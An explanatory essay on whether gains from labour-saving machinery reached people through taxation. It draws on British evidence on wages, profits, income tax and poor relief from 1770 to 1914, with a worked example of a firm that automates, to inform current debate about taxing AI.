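# Have the gains from labour-saving technology been shared through taxation? The historical record and proposals to tax AI

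## How gains from machines reach people, and how to tell whether taxation did it

Labour-saving technology lets people produce the same output with fewer hours of work. Cotton spinning is the standard early example. At the start of the eighteenth century, turning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour. Samuel Crompton's spinning mule cut that to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and power-assisted mules had cut it to 300 by around 1795 (Acemoglu and Johnson, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, 2024). Such savings can reach people through cheaper goods, higher wages, shorter working hours or larger profits for owners. Governments may also tax some of the gain and spend it on public services or on transfers, which are payments such as pensions and poor relief that people receive without current work in return. How much taxation has shared these gains since the Industrial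 Revolution bears on what people can reasonably expect from taxes on artificial intelligence (AI).

The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machines did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers". Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth note in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015) that he thought such harm was limited to narrow circumstances and expected higher productivity to raise saving and, in the long run, demand for labour. Most later economists came to a similar view. Mokyr and colleagues find no mass unemployment from machines in the Industrial Revolution, although factories destroyed the trades of handloom weavers and frame knitters, and British wages grew slowly for decades.

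The argument has revived because workers in the United States now receive an unusually small part of national income. That part, called the labour share, includes pay and benefits, and it is at a record low for businesses outside farming, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), which reports a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve. Barr said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, and that no one knows how widely its benefits will spread.

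### The channels

Competition can pass the gains from machines on to consumers. When several firms can buy the same machine, each can win customers by charging less, so the price falls towards the new, lower cost. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated that innovators in US businesses outside farming kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of their innovations over the postwar period (his study covers 1948 to 2001). He concluded that most of the benefit went to consumers. *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports the figure. The estimate does not show whether the consumers who gained were rich or poor. It also implies that a tax on innovators' extra profits could have reached only a small share of the total benefit.

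Gains are less certain to reach people through wages. What an employer will pay depends on marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add. A machine that takes over people's tasks can lower this even as it raises average output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson describe two ways in which demand for labour can still grow. Cheaper output may increase sales enough that the firm, or another industry that uses its product, hires more people. Cheap machine-spun yarn increased demand for handloom weavers in this way between about 1780 and 1800. New technology may also create new tasks for people, which Acemoglu and Johnson consider the more powerful effect. They add that workers who cannot bargain together or vote may see little of the gain even when technology favours them.

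Workers can take a wage gain as shorter hours instead of more money. Someone whose hourly pay rises by a tenth can work about 9 per cent less and take home the same amount. But the owner of an expensive machine has a reason to keep it running, so shortening the working day tends to require a bargain or a law. Hours can also rise. Mokyr and colleagues cite a review by Voth, who argued that British workers worked longer hours in return for their modest wage gains up to 1850.

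Gains that a firm does not pass on remain as profit, and who benefits from profit depends on who owns firms. In the United States ownership is very uneven. The richest tenth of households holds 59 per cent of wealth according to the Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts, a figure that Barr (2026) used in *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, their share was nearly three-quarters, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The poorer half of households holds less than 3 per cent in both sources.

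Taxation differs from these channels because it can only redistribute gains. A government takes part of what someone has already received as profit, wages or spending power, and then pays it out again.

Few studies measure several channels at once, but Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2020) did so for French manufacturing between 1995 and 2017 in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*. To isolate the effect of automation, they used productivity gains at firms' existing foreign machinery suppliers, which in effect made machines cheaper for some firms than for others. A 10 per cent increase in automation raised a firm's employment by roughly 3.7 per cent, and its sales by about as much. Consumer prices fell and profits rose, so buyers and owners gained, as did the people the firms hired. Wages did not detectably change, and the labour share fell. Some of the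 new jobs came at the expense of competitors, and employment across whole industries rose only where French firms faced competition from imports.

### A firm that needs 60 workers where it needed 100

A hypothetical firm employs 100 people at $50,000 a year each and sells 100,000 units a year at $100 each. A new machine allows 60 people to make the same number of units, so the wage bill falls by $2 million a year. The machine costs $500,000 a year in wear and financing, including a return just large enough to make buying it worthwhile. That leaves $1.5 million a year to divide.

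Competition from rivals that install similar machines first forces the firm to cut its price from $100 to $91, which saves buyers $900,000. The 60 remaining workers then bargain for a rise of $4,000 each, which costs the firm $240,000. They could instead take the same sum as shorter hours. The firm would keep their pay at $50,000, cut the 40-hour week to about 37 hours and hire roughly five more people to cover the gap. Either way, the firm is left with $360,000 in extra profit. A 25 per cent tax on profit takes $90,000 of that, and the owners keep $270,000.

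The government therefore receives 6 per cent of the gain, although the tax rate is 25 per cent. The same rate brings in quite different sums under other market conditions.

| Who receives the $1.5 million | Some competition, workers who bargain | Full competition | A patent, no bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers, through lower prices | $900,000 | $1,500,000 | $0 |
| The 60 remaining workers | $240,000 | $0 | $0 |
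| Government, through a 25% profit tax | $90,000 | $0 | $375,000 |
| Owners, after tax | $270,000 | $0 | $1,125,000 |

Under full competition, the tax collects nothing from the machine, but the gain is still widely spread. With a patent and no bargaining, only the tax moves any of the gain away from the owners. In July 2026, Barr described two similar possibilities for AI. Competition may turn it into a cheap commodity, or a few firms may dominate and the returns may go mainly to their owners. Sharing the gain would depend far more on taxation in the second case.

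The table does not include the 40 people who lost their jobs, who together earned $2 million a year. If the government gave them the whole $90,000, each would receive $2,250. The $375,000 from the patent holder would give them $9,375 each. The government also loses the taxes on their old wages until they find other work. The example assumes that output stays fixed, but output at the French firms did not. Lower prices may bring in more customers, but sales would have to grow by two-thirds before the firm needed all 100 people again.

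The firm also shows why the labour share is an awkward guide to workers' welfare. Suppose it spends $3 million a year on materials. Before the machine arrives, it adds $7 million of value and pays $5 million of that to workers, a labour share of 71 per cent. After the machine, the price cut and the pay rise, it adds $6.1 million and pays out $3.24 million, a share of 53 per cent. Each remaining worker earns 8 per cent more. Both things are true at once because of a simple identity:

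wage = labour share × output per worker

Wages rise when output per worker grows proportionally faster than the labour share shrinks. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) applied this reasoning to whole economies and estimated that the falling labour share accounted for about 16 per cent of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their estimate is for average wages and assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because firms have gained market power, they expect wages to fall too.

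### Who bears a tax and who gains from it

Tax incidence means who ends up poorer because of a tax, regardless of who pays it to the government. The firm in the example sends the government $90,000, but the loss falls on people. The owners may bear all of it. If the firm can recover a third by raising prices, its customers bear that third, and if it gives its workers a smaller pay rise, they bear some too. Similarly, an employer may pay a payroll tax, which is a tax on wages, and then offer lower wages than it otherwise would. Economists have to estimate who bears a tax because the law specifies only who must pay it.

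A progressive tax takes a larger share of high incomes than of low ones, and a regressive tax does the reverse. Suppose a tax on everyday goods costs a household on $20,000 a year $1,000 and a household on $200,000 a year $2,000. The richer household pays twice as much, but the tax is regressive because it takes 5 per cent of the lower income and 1 per cent of the higher. If the government then returns the $3,000 as two equal payments of $1,500, the poorer household ends up $500 ahead and the richer one $500 behind. A regressive tax can therefore pay for a programme that narrows the gap between rich and poor, while the money from a progressive tax may be spent on other things, such as a war or interest to bondholders.

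Economists also distinguish between changing incomes before tax and redistributing them afterwards through taxes and transfers. The price cut and the pay rise in the example, like union rights, minimum wages and rules against monopoly, change what people earn or what their earnings buy before the government collects anything. Taxes can also affect later incomes before tax. A tax may pay for schools, and the pupils may earn higher wages twenty years later, which statisticians will record as income before tax. Comparing incomes before and after tax in a single year misses that effect.

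### Why the answer has to be an inference

No tax return has a line for income from machines. The invented firm would report $360,000 more profit than the year before, but cheaper materials or a rival's bankruptcy could produce the same entry. The workers' pay rise would look like any other wages. The $900,000 that went to buyers would appear in the firm's return only as lower revenue. The treasury pools the tax with all its other receipts, so nobody can trace a dollar from a particular factory to a particular pension.

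Historians and economists therefore work from indirect signs, most commonly the labour share, but a change in the labour share can have several explanations. In the United States, it fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent at the start of 2026, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. Autor and Kausik list five leading explanations from the research literature: technology, globalisation, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. The timing of the decline also does not establish whether AI contributed to it. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains so far predate AI.

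Even the size of the fall depends on definitions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides pay by the value of output, including taxes on production and imports. Haver Analytics, an economic data company, subtracts those taxes because the money goes to neither workers nor owners. The choice matters more than usual in 2026 because US customs duties have surged, and higher duties lower workers' official share even if employers and workers divide the rest as before. On its own measure, which runs to early 2026, Haver Analytics finds that AI has not yet brought the steep fall that many people expect. A broader statistic, employees' pay as a share of gross domestic income, stood at 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third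 quarter* (2026). The low level is hard to doubt because separate measures agree on it. Barr also said that a downward trend remains after adjustments for how statisticians assign income to labour and capital. How much of the decline machines caused can still only be estimated.

### Three tests

Three questions make the evidence from different periods comparable, even though none of them can trace the gains from a particular machine.

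Identifying who paid the taxes requires knowing their incidence (who ultimately bore the burden) as well as who was legally liable. If most revenue came from owners of capital and people with high incomes, taxation could have moved some of the gains from machines to other people. If it came from duties on beer, sugar and soap, or from deductions from wages, workers and poor households largely paid for whatever they got back.

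Whether taxation shared the gains depends on who received the spending. Tax revenue can go to armies and creditors rather than to the sick and the old. If the rich paid heavy taxes in a period but the government spent the money on warships, taxation shared little of the gains. The spending to consider includes public services as well as cash payments, and the rules about who could claim them also matter.

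One question is whether any levy was tied to the technology itself. A general profits tax applies both to a mechanised mill and to a landlord whose rents happened to rise, so some of the gains from machines may reach the public without any decision to tax machines. A levy counts as tied if lawmakers charged it on the machines, on their output because machines had made it, or on the firms that used them in place of workers. Such a levy could still do badly on the other two questions. If the mill passed a machine tax on to people buying cheap cloth, and the government spent the proceeds on its debts, the tax would not have shared any of the gains.

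## Wages and profits in industrial Britain, 1770–1900

In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), the German socialist Friedrich Engels described manufacturers growing rich while their workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after Engels in *Engels' pause* (2009). He estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage (what a wage would buy) rose by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

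Labour's share of national income was about 60 per cent in the late eighteenth century. Allen found that it fell to about half by the middle of the nineteenth and returned to its old level around 1900. Capital's share rose from 20 per cent to more than 40 per cent, and the yearly return on capital rose from about 10 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Other historians have since disputed most of these figures. If the figures are right, the owners of mills, houses and railways received most of the early gains from mechanisation, and a tax on profits could have raised a great deal of money.

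### Allen's model

Allen explains both the pause and the recovery with one model of the British economy. In the model, output depends on labour, capital and land, and better technology has the same effect as adding workers. After 1800 the new industries were large enough for this to affect the whole economy. A more productive workforce also needed more capital, which meant houses and streets for the growing towns as well as machines.

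Employers could not easily replace capital with labour when capital became scarce. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily they could do so. It is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labour when their relative cost changes by 1 per cent. Allen estimated that it was about 0.2 in 1810, so a 10 per cent change in relative cost altered the ratio by only 2 per cent. Scarcity therefore raised capital's return and its share of income, and wages stagnated.

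The higher profits then paid for the missing capital. Household budgets from the period suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumed that capitalists and landlords did all the saving. From the historical data he estimated:

investment = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share) × national income

The country would invest 6.7 per cent of its income if profits and rents were each 20 per cent of income, and 9.2 per cent if profits were 40 per cent and rents 10 per cent. Actual investment rose from about 6 per cent of output in 1760 to 11 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s. By the middle of the century, capital was growing as fast as the workforce and its technology required. The return on capital stopped rising, and from then on productivity growth raised wages too.

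The equation also gives a rough idea of how much a tax on profits would have reduced investment. If the government had taken £100 from capitalists and given it to workers, investment would have fallen by about £20 and workers' spending would have risen by £100. In Allen's model, such a transfer would have relieved poverty at once and slightly delayed later wage growth.

Allen removed factors from the model to test which ones mattered. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, neither the economy nor inequality grew. When he removed population growth, wages almost kept up with output, because the country no longer had to house and equip so many extra people. But population growth alone cannot explain the pause, since it continued at the same rate after 1860 while wages rose.

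Allen fitted the model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so its success in reproducing the timing of the pause counts in its favour. However, it worked almost as well when he refitted it to Gregory Clark's rival wage series, which shows workers faring better in the period. The model's fit therefore cannot show which wage series is correct.

### Which price to divide wages by

Nicholas Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's data on earnings but reached a different conclusion about who gained. He first corrected the headline comparison between output per worker and real wages, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose 39 per cent by Allen's method, and real wages rose 18 per cent by Allen's preferred index of living costs.

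Crafts's larger change concerns prices. Workers' living standards depend on the price of what they buy, which in this period was mainly food. The labour share depends on the price of what they make, because employers pay wages out of sales. If *w* is the money wage, *L* the number of workers, *p* the price of output and *Y* the quantity of output, then:

labour share = *wL* / *pY* = (*w*/*p*) / (*Y*/*L*)

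This rearranges the identity wage = labour share × output per worker, with the wage measured in units of output (*w*/*p*, the product wage).

Suppose every worker in a country makes cloth and eats imported bread. Each makes 10 yards a week, which sell for 240 pence at 24 pence a yard. The weekly wage is 144 pence, so labour's share is 60 per cent. A better machine raises output to 15 yards, and competition cuts the price to 16 pence a yard. Output is still worth 240 pence and the wage is still 144 pence, so labour's share is unchanged. The price of bread has not changed either, so the workers can buy no more of it than before.

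The whole gain has gone to people who buy cloth, since neither the wage measured in bread nor the owners' income has changed. A historian who compared that unchanged wage with the 50 per cent rise in output would wrongly conclude that labour's share had fallen to 40 per cent and that the owners had taken the difference.

Many buyers of British cloth lived abroad. Cotton goods made up 42 per cent of British exports by value in 1814–16, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. Crafts cites figures showing that the price of British exports relative to imports fell by 44 per cent between 1801 and 1840. A British tax on profits could not have recovered the gains that foreign customers received through lower prices.

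With newer estimates of output and prices, whether the labour share rose or fell depends on the choice of price index. Output per worker rose by 26 per cent between 1800 and 1840. Earnings rose by 34 per cent when divided by the price of output, but by only 16 per cent when divided by the cost of living. Crafts starts from a labour share of 55.8 per cent in 1800. Using the price of output raises it to 59.2 per cent in 1840, whereas using the cost of living would lower it to about 51 per cent, close to Allen's figure. The table compares Crafts's and Allen's estimates with those Clark published for England in 2010.

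| Share of national income, per cent | 1770 | 1800 | 1840 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour: Allen | 56.5 | 55.8 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Labour: Crafts | 61.0 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Labour: Clark | 58.4 | 57.7 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| Profits: Allen | 21.8 | 25.9 | 38.5 | 47.1 |
| Profits: Crafts | 17.2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Profits: Clark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Land rents: Allen | 21.7 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
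| Land rents: Crafts | 21.8 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 8.5 |
| Land rents: Clark | 20.2 | 17.7 | 10.8 | 7.7 |

Crafts's published wage and output indices for 1860 imply a labour share of about 62 per cent, not 60.2, but neither figure shows a fall. On his estimates, profits grew at the expense of land rents, so income moved from the old rich to the new rich. He thinks wages rose slowly mainly because there was little extra output to share. Steam power added only about 0.02 per cent a year to output per worker between 1800 and 1830. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4 per cent of workers.

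Allen had foreseen an objection about relative prices, so he recalculated the shares in current money, which avoids the choice of price index. Labour's share still fell, from 50 per cent in 1801 to 45 per cent in 1841. This calculation used older estimates of national income. In later work, which Crafts cites, Allen used contemporary tables of the incomes of different classes and put labour's share at 56.6 per cent in both 1798 and 1846. Allen's own later figures thus show no fall, which makes it hard to maintain that labour's share fell steeply before 1850. Like all the estimates in the table, these figures show profits rising and rents shrinking.

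### More people, and more days of work

England's population grew from about 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. In *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson attribute the stagnation of wages to this population growth rather than to capitalists taking the gains. When more people work a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less output, so employers pay less.

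They used the Black Death to measure the effect of population on wages, since it killed a large part of the population in 1348 and was followed by much higher wages. Their estimates imply that before industrialisation, a 10 per cent rise in population with no change in productivity cut wages by between 6 and 7 per cent. By 1860 the same rise would have cut them by about 4 per cent, because coal had replaced firewood and animal fodder as the main source of energy and production depended less on land. This offers an explanation for Allen's observation that wages rose after 1860 even though population kept growing.

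*Considering the counterfactual* (Crafts and Mills, 2021) also attributes most of the slow progress of wages to population growth. It estimates that before 1760 population could grow by up to 0.4 per cent a year without reducing wages, and that this limit then rose to 1.5 per cent. Actual growth between 1770 and 1820 was 1.13 per cent a year. Crafts calculated that, under the conditions of earlier centuries, this growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by 12 per cent over those fifty years. Workers therefore gained from industrialisation partly because it prevented a fall in wages, a benefit that no wage series can show.

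Some historians think pay rose faster. Clark's figures show real earnings rising by 46.5 per cent between 1780 and 1840. He also estimates slower output growth than other historians do, which would mean that workers gained the most. Allen objects to parts of Clark's price index. He also says Clark's output estimate depends on people having hidden more property income from the tax authorities in 1801 than earlier researchers believed. Even Clark's wage series shows a pause in growth, though a milder one.

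Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, estimated earnings from the pay of workers hired by the year. Most earlier studies multiplied a day's pay by an assumed 250 working days. Humphries and Weisdorf collected 6,800 yearly payments to men and added the estimated value of the board and lodging that often came with the job. Their series rises by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840. But they also infer, by comparing yearly with daily pay, that the working year had lengthened to well over 300 days by the Industrial Revolution. To the extent that people earned more by working more days, the gain came from their extra work rather than from machines. The method also assumes that day labourers could earn as much in a year as men on annual contracts. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either this series or Clark's to the one he and Allen use.

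Despite these disagreements, all three series imply that real wages grew slowly between 1780 and 1840, by an average of roughly 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent a year, compared with Allen's figure of 1.6 per cent for 1860–1900. Even on the highest estimate, a person who started work in 1780 would have seen their real pay rise by less than a third in forty years.

### The handloom weavers

National averages also hide what happened to people whose trades disappeared, most clearly the handloom weavers. Cheap machine-spun yarn made them prosperous at first. According to wage records that Crafts cites, a weaver's weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, then fell back to 75 pence by 1830. The number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850.

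Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that handloom weavers' prosperity helped to bring in the machine that replaced them. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1803, passed the shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, compared with 65 for a good handloom weaver. The machine could still compete because factories ran for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid women less than handloom weavers earned. A second invention, which prepared the yarn in advance, let one weaver and an assistant run two looms. Allen calculates that if handloom weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and a power loom would have needed to make about 64 passes a minute to be worth installing.

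The power loom cannot explain all of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Acemoglu and Johnson report that weekly earnings had already fallen to 99 pence by 1820, when Britain had about 14,150 power looms. Those looms were hardly faster than a good handloom weaver, according to Allen's figures. Weaving was easy to learn, and people kept entering the trade as pay fell, so overcrowding probably caused much of the early decline. Power looms became far more important afterwards. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two of them could make up to fifteen times as much cloth as a cottage weaver, and by 1833 there were at least 100,000 of them.

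Evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1835 suggests that the amount of food a weaver's earnings would buy fell by nearly two-thirds between about 1800 and 1818–25. Weavers had reason to stress their poverty because they were petitioning for help, but unsympathetic observers described the same decline. Many weavers also worked longer to make up for lower rates, some of them 14 to 16 hours a day.

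Few weavers could move to better work. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, and they preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Some weavers also refused to give up control of their hours. Factory workers had not shared in the gains either, since their real wages fell by about 10 per cent between 1806 and 1820.

In *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers* (1827), Parliament's Select Committee on Emigration blamed the weavers' distress on both the power loom and a slump in trade. The committee held that a commercial country should protect labour-saving inventions even though some people would suffer. Because other occupations were full and local poor relief was nearly exhausted in many places, it proposed spending £75,000 to settle about 1,200 families in the North American colonies. The plan would have helped 6,000 to 7,000 people, when more than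 200,000 worked at handlooms.

Women had lost an even more widespread source of income a generation earlier. Allen estimates that spinning employed most women in England by 1770. Machine-made yarn then became so cheap that they stopped spinning at home, and their families had to live on the husband's wage. Wage series for men, including Humphries and Weisdorf's, do not capture this loss. Threshing machines later deprived many farm labourers of their winter earnings.

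The labour share does not fall when some workers' losses are matched by other workers' gains. Building labourers and handloom weavers earned similar amounts around 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much. A country can therefore have a stable labour share while a quarter of a million people lose their livelihoods. Sharing the gains with displaced workers would have required transfers aimed at them, regardless of how total profits changed.

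### Why wages rose after the middle of the century

On Allen's figures, real wages grew by 0.9 per cent a year between 1830 and 1860 and by 1.6 per cent a year between 1860 and 1900. In the later period they grew faster than output per worker, which rose by 1.0 per cent a year.

Allen attributes the rise in living standards mainly to the capital that profits had financed. He accepts that cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate also helped, but thinks they mattered less because his model reproduces most of the rise without them. That argument is weaker for these decades than for earlier ones, because the model leaves out foreign trade and migration and its errors grow after 1860. The model also has only one good, so it cannot represent a fall in the price of food relative to manufactures.

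Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the kind of technology and on workers' power. Railways and heavy industry created new work in design, maintenance and administration, whereas earlier textile machines had mostly replaced people. More men gained the vote, and trade unions won more freedom to bargain. These explanations are compatible with Allen's, and nobody has measured how much each contributed.

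By 1900 the average real wage was more than twice its 1840 level. Taxes and transfers can have contributed only a little directly to this rise, because Parliament did not introduce old-age pensions until 1908 or national health and unemployment insurance until 1911.

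## Taxes, poor relief and early social insurance, 1793–1914

British governments taxed heavily during the Industrial Revolution, but they spent most of the money on wars and war debts. In 1811, during the war with France, central taxes took 24 per cent of national income, according to Hartwell's *Taxation in England During the Industrial Revolution* (1981). The army, the navy and their weapons accounted for 59 per cent of government spending that year, and charges on the national debt for another 30 per cent. A separate local tax, the poor rate, funded cash support for the poor.

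### The wartime income tax

When war with France began in 1793, most revenue came from customs duties on imports and excise duties on goods made in Britain, such as beer, soap and candles. These could not pay for a long war, and in 1799 the prime minister, William Pitt, introduced Britain's first income tax. People with less than £60 a year paid nothing. The rate rose in steps on incomes between £60 and £200, and people with more than £200 paid 10 per cent. Parliament dropped the tax during a short peace in 1802, revived it at half the rate in 1803 and restored the full rate by 1806.

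O'Brien (2007), in *The Triumph and Denouement of the British Fiscal State*, calculated that the war led governments to raise £542 million more in taxes between 1793 and 1815 than they would have collected at pre-war levels. The income tax raised £156 million of this, and the next most productive tax, on malt for brewing, £42 million.

Industrial profits largely escaped the income tax. Landowners, farmers and holders of government debt paid more than 70 per cent of it, because officials could check rents and deduct tax from debt interest before paying it out. Merchants and manufacturers could understate their earnings much more easily. Between 1803 and 1814, assessed income from land and houses rose by 56 per cent, while assessed income from trade, industry and the professions rose by only 6 per cent. O'Brien thinks commercial and industrial profits may really have grown by 3 per cent a year,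 or nearly 40 per cent over the period.

Parliament did not tax machinery, and ironmasters defeated a proposed tax on iron. Pitt put a duty on raw cotton in 1798, which raised £9.4 million by the end of the war. It was the closest Parliament came to taxing the mechanised industries, but it applied to all imported cotton, including the cotton that handloom weavers used. Growth in the quantity of taxed goods accounted for only 9 per cent of the extra war revenue, partly because the fastest-growing industries paid so little tax.

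O'Brien estimates that up to 60 per cent of the war taxes came from affluent people. Governments tripled the duty on wine but kept those on soap, candles and printed cotton at their pre-war rates. But his estimate relies on contemporary opinion about who bought what and assigns the whole tobacco duty to the affluent, so the true share may be lower. He also judges that the richest tenth paid far less tax than their share of the country's income would have implied.

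### Repeal in 1816 and return in 1842

The government wanted to keep the income tax after the war, but the House of Commons refused in 1816. Petitions had arrived from all over the country. One from merchants, bankers and traders in the City of London carried more than 22,000 signatures, while a counter-petition attracted 27 (Cousins, 2021, *The Commercial Interest and the Early Income Taxes, 1799–1842*). Opponents objected that the tax let officials inquire into private affairs, treated a tradesman's uncertain earnings like a landlord's secure rents, and paid for government waste.

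The prime minister, Lord Liverpool, said in 1815 that the commercial classes complained loudest about the income tax although it burdened them least. Cousins gives these taxpayers a leading part in its repeal. The historian Fakhri Shehab instead stressed the government's weakness and the opposition Whigs' efforts to stir up hostility.

Repeal left the government dependent on taxes on goods just as the cost of the war debt peaked. The table combines Hartwell's figures for central government with estimates of poor relief in England and Wales. The relief figures in the first two columns are for 1803 and 1813.

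| Per cent | 1801 | 1811 | 1821 | 1831 | 1851 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customs and excise, share of revenue | 55 | 57 | 69 | 72 | 65 |
| Land, property and income taxes, share of revenue | 35 | 29 | 14 | 10 | 18 |
| Debt charges, share of central spending | 33 | 30 | 55 | 56 | 52 |
| Poor relief, share of GDP | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

In 1821 the government paid £32 million in debt charges, about 11 per cent of national income, while parishes spent £7 million on the poor. People who received debt interest had paid income tax on it during the war, but after 1816 they kept all of it. The taxes a labourer paid on beer, tea and sugar therefore helped to fund an untaxed income for people rich enough to have lent to the state. Hartwell points out that the debt also helped London to become a financial centre, which he thinks assisted industry, but any such benefit would have reached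 the labourer only indirectly.

Robert Peel's government brought the income tax back in 1842, at 7 pence in the pound (2.9 per cent) on incomes above £150 a year. In exchange, it cut or removed the customs duties on more than 750 articles. Peel could afford to do this because most duties raised little money. An inquiry in 1840 had found that just nine of the 872 articles subject to duty brought in 85 per cent of the revenue. Cousins attributes the return of the income tax partly to a change in commercial opinion, as industrialists with different priorities gained influence at the expense of the old trading interests.

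By 1851 the income tax supplied about a tenth of central revenue. Because over half of central spending still went on the debt, the tax helped poorer people mainly by allowing lower taxes on what they bought. Government spending also fell from 19 per cent of national product in 1822 to 9 per cent in 1870, so relative to the economy there was less taxation of every kind and less money available to redistribute.

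### Poor relief and the reform of 1834

Laws that Parliament completed in 1601 required each parish in England and Wales to support residents who could not support themselves. Local officials collected a tax on property, called the poor rate, and paid the money out as weekly pensions, allowances for large families or help for people without work. Lindert's *Social spending and the welfare state* reports that the cost rose from about 1 per cent of GDP in the mid-eighteenth century to 2.66 per cent in 1820. The Netherlands spent 1.3 per cent in 1820, and France spent 0.6 per cent in 1830.

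George Boyer, an economic historian at Cornell University, attributes part of the increase to falling farm wages in southern England and the decline of cottage industries, especially wool spinning. To that extent, poor relief compensated some families who had lost work to machines. Many southern parishes also topped up wages in years of high food prices. The most famous scale for these payments, which magistrates adopted at Speenhamland in Berkshire in 1795, guaranteed each household an income based on the price of bread and family size.

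The places that gained most from machinery spent the least on poor relief. In 1831 parishes in Sussex spent 19s 4d per inhabitant, while those in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, spent 4s 5d. Boyer notes that most historians attribute such gaps to the greater poverty of the farming south, although Steven King has argued that local attitudes to welfare mattered more. Each parish taxed only its own property, so the owner of a Manchester mill paid nothing towards relief for unemployed labourers in Sussex, however large his profits.

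Some of the money also effectively went to employers. Grain farmers needed many workers at harvest and few in winter, and they dominated parish meetings because votes depended on property. If a farmer who paid a third of the parish's rates laid off men every winter, his neighbours, including shopkeepers and small farmers who hired nobody, would pay two-thirds of the cost of keeping those men nearby until spring. Boyer concludes that part of the rise in relief was a subsidy to such farmers rather than a transfer to labourers.

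Critics such as the economist Thomas Malthus had attacked the system for years. In 1830–31 farm labourers across the south rioted and broke threshing machines, and the government appointed a royal commission to investigate the poor laws. Its report led to the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, which grouped parishes into larger unions under a central commission. Most of these unions built workhouses. The commissioners then tried to stop relief to able-bodied people in their own homes and make them enter the workhouse to get help, which reformers expected most people to refuse.

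Historians disagree about how strictly the unions obeyed. Many continued to help unemployed men at home, especially in industrial towns during slumps. But real spending per person fell by 43 per cent between 1831 and 1841. Relief fell to 1.12 per cent of GDP in 1840 and 0.86 per cent in 1860, while profits took a growing share of national income on all the main estimates. Boyer thinks the Act reduced relief spending partly by weakening the farmers who had profited from that spending.

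A second campaign against relief outside the workhouse cut the number of people receiving it by a third between 1871 and 1876. By the end of the century, many poor people were too ashamed to apply. In York, 3,451 people received poor relief in 1900, although a survey counted 7,230 living in severe poverty.

### Did any government before 1910 take from the rich and give to the poor?

In *The Rise and Future of Progressive Redistribution*, Lindert (2017) argues that very few governments can have redistributed much to the poor before about 1910. He finds only two possible cases, Britain and the Netherlands during the French wars, where governments could have redistributed as much as they did around 1910. He does not claim to have measured this wartime redistribution, and the amount around 1910 was also small.

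Lindert shows how small the redistribution was with a deliberately unrealistic calculation for Britain in 1911, when direct taxes were 5.4 per cent of national income and social transfers were less than 1.4 per cent. He imagined that the government took all of the 5.4 per cent from the very richest people, gave 1.4 per cent to the very poorest and spread the rest evenly across the middle. This would have cut inequality by 6.1 points on the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 100 (one person has all the income). The actual reduction in 1977 was 13.5 points.

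Hartwell's figures suggest that wartime Britain could have matched this. In 1811 taxes on land, property and income took about 7 per cent of national income, and in 1813 poor relief cost 2.6 per cent of GDP. Both shares were higher than in 1911. But these taxes, which fell on the rich, mostly paid for soldiers, ships and interest. Customs and excise took another 14 per cent of national income, much of it from people with little to spare.

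The view that British taxation was regressive is compatible with Lindert's, because he compares each budget with one that taxes everyone at the same rate and pays benefits in proportion to income. Generous poor relief could therefore outweigh regressive taxes. Parishes relieved about 11 per cent of the population in 1802–03, and those families may well have gained overall. A labourer who stayed in work paid the duties and received no relief. O'Brien thinks the tax burden on each class cannot be measured, because too little evidence survives of what different people earned and bought.

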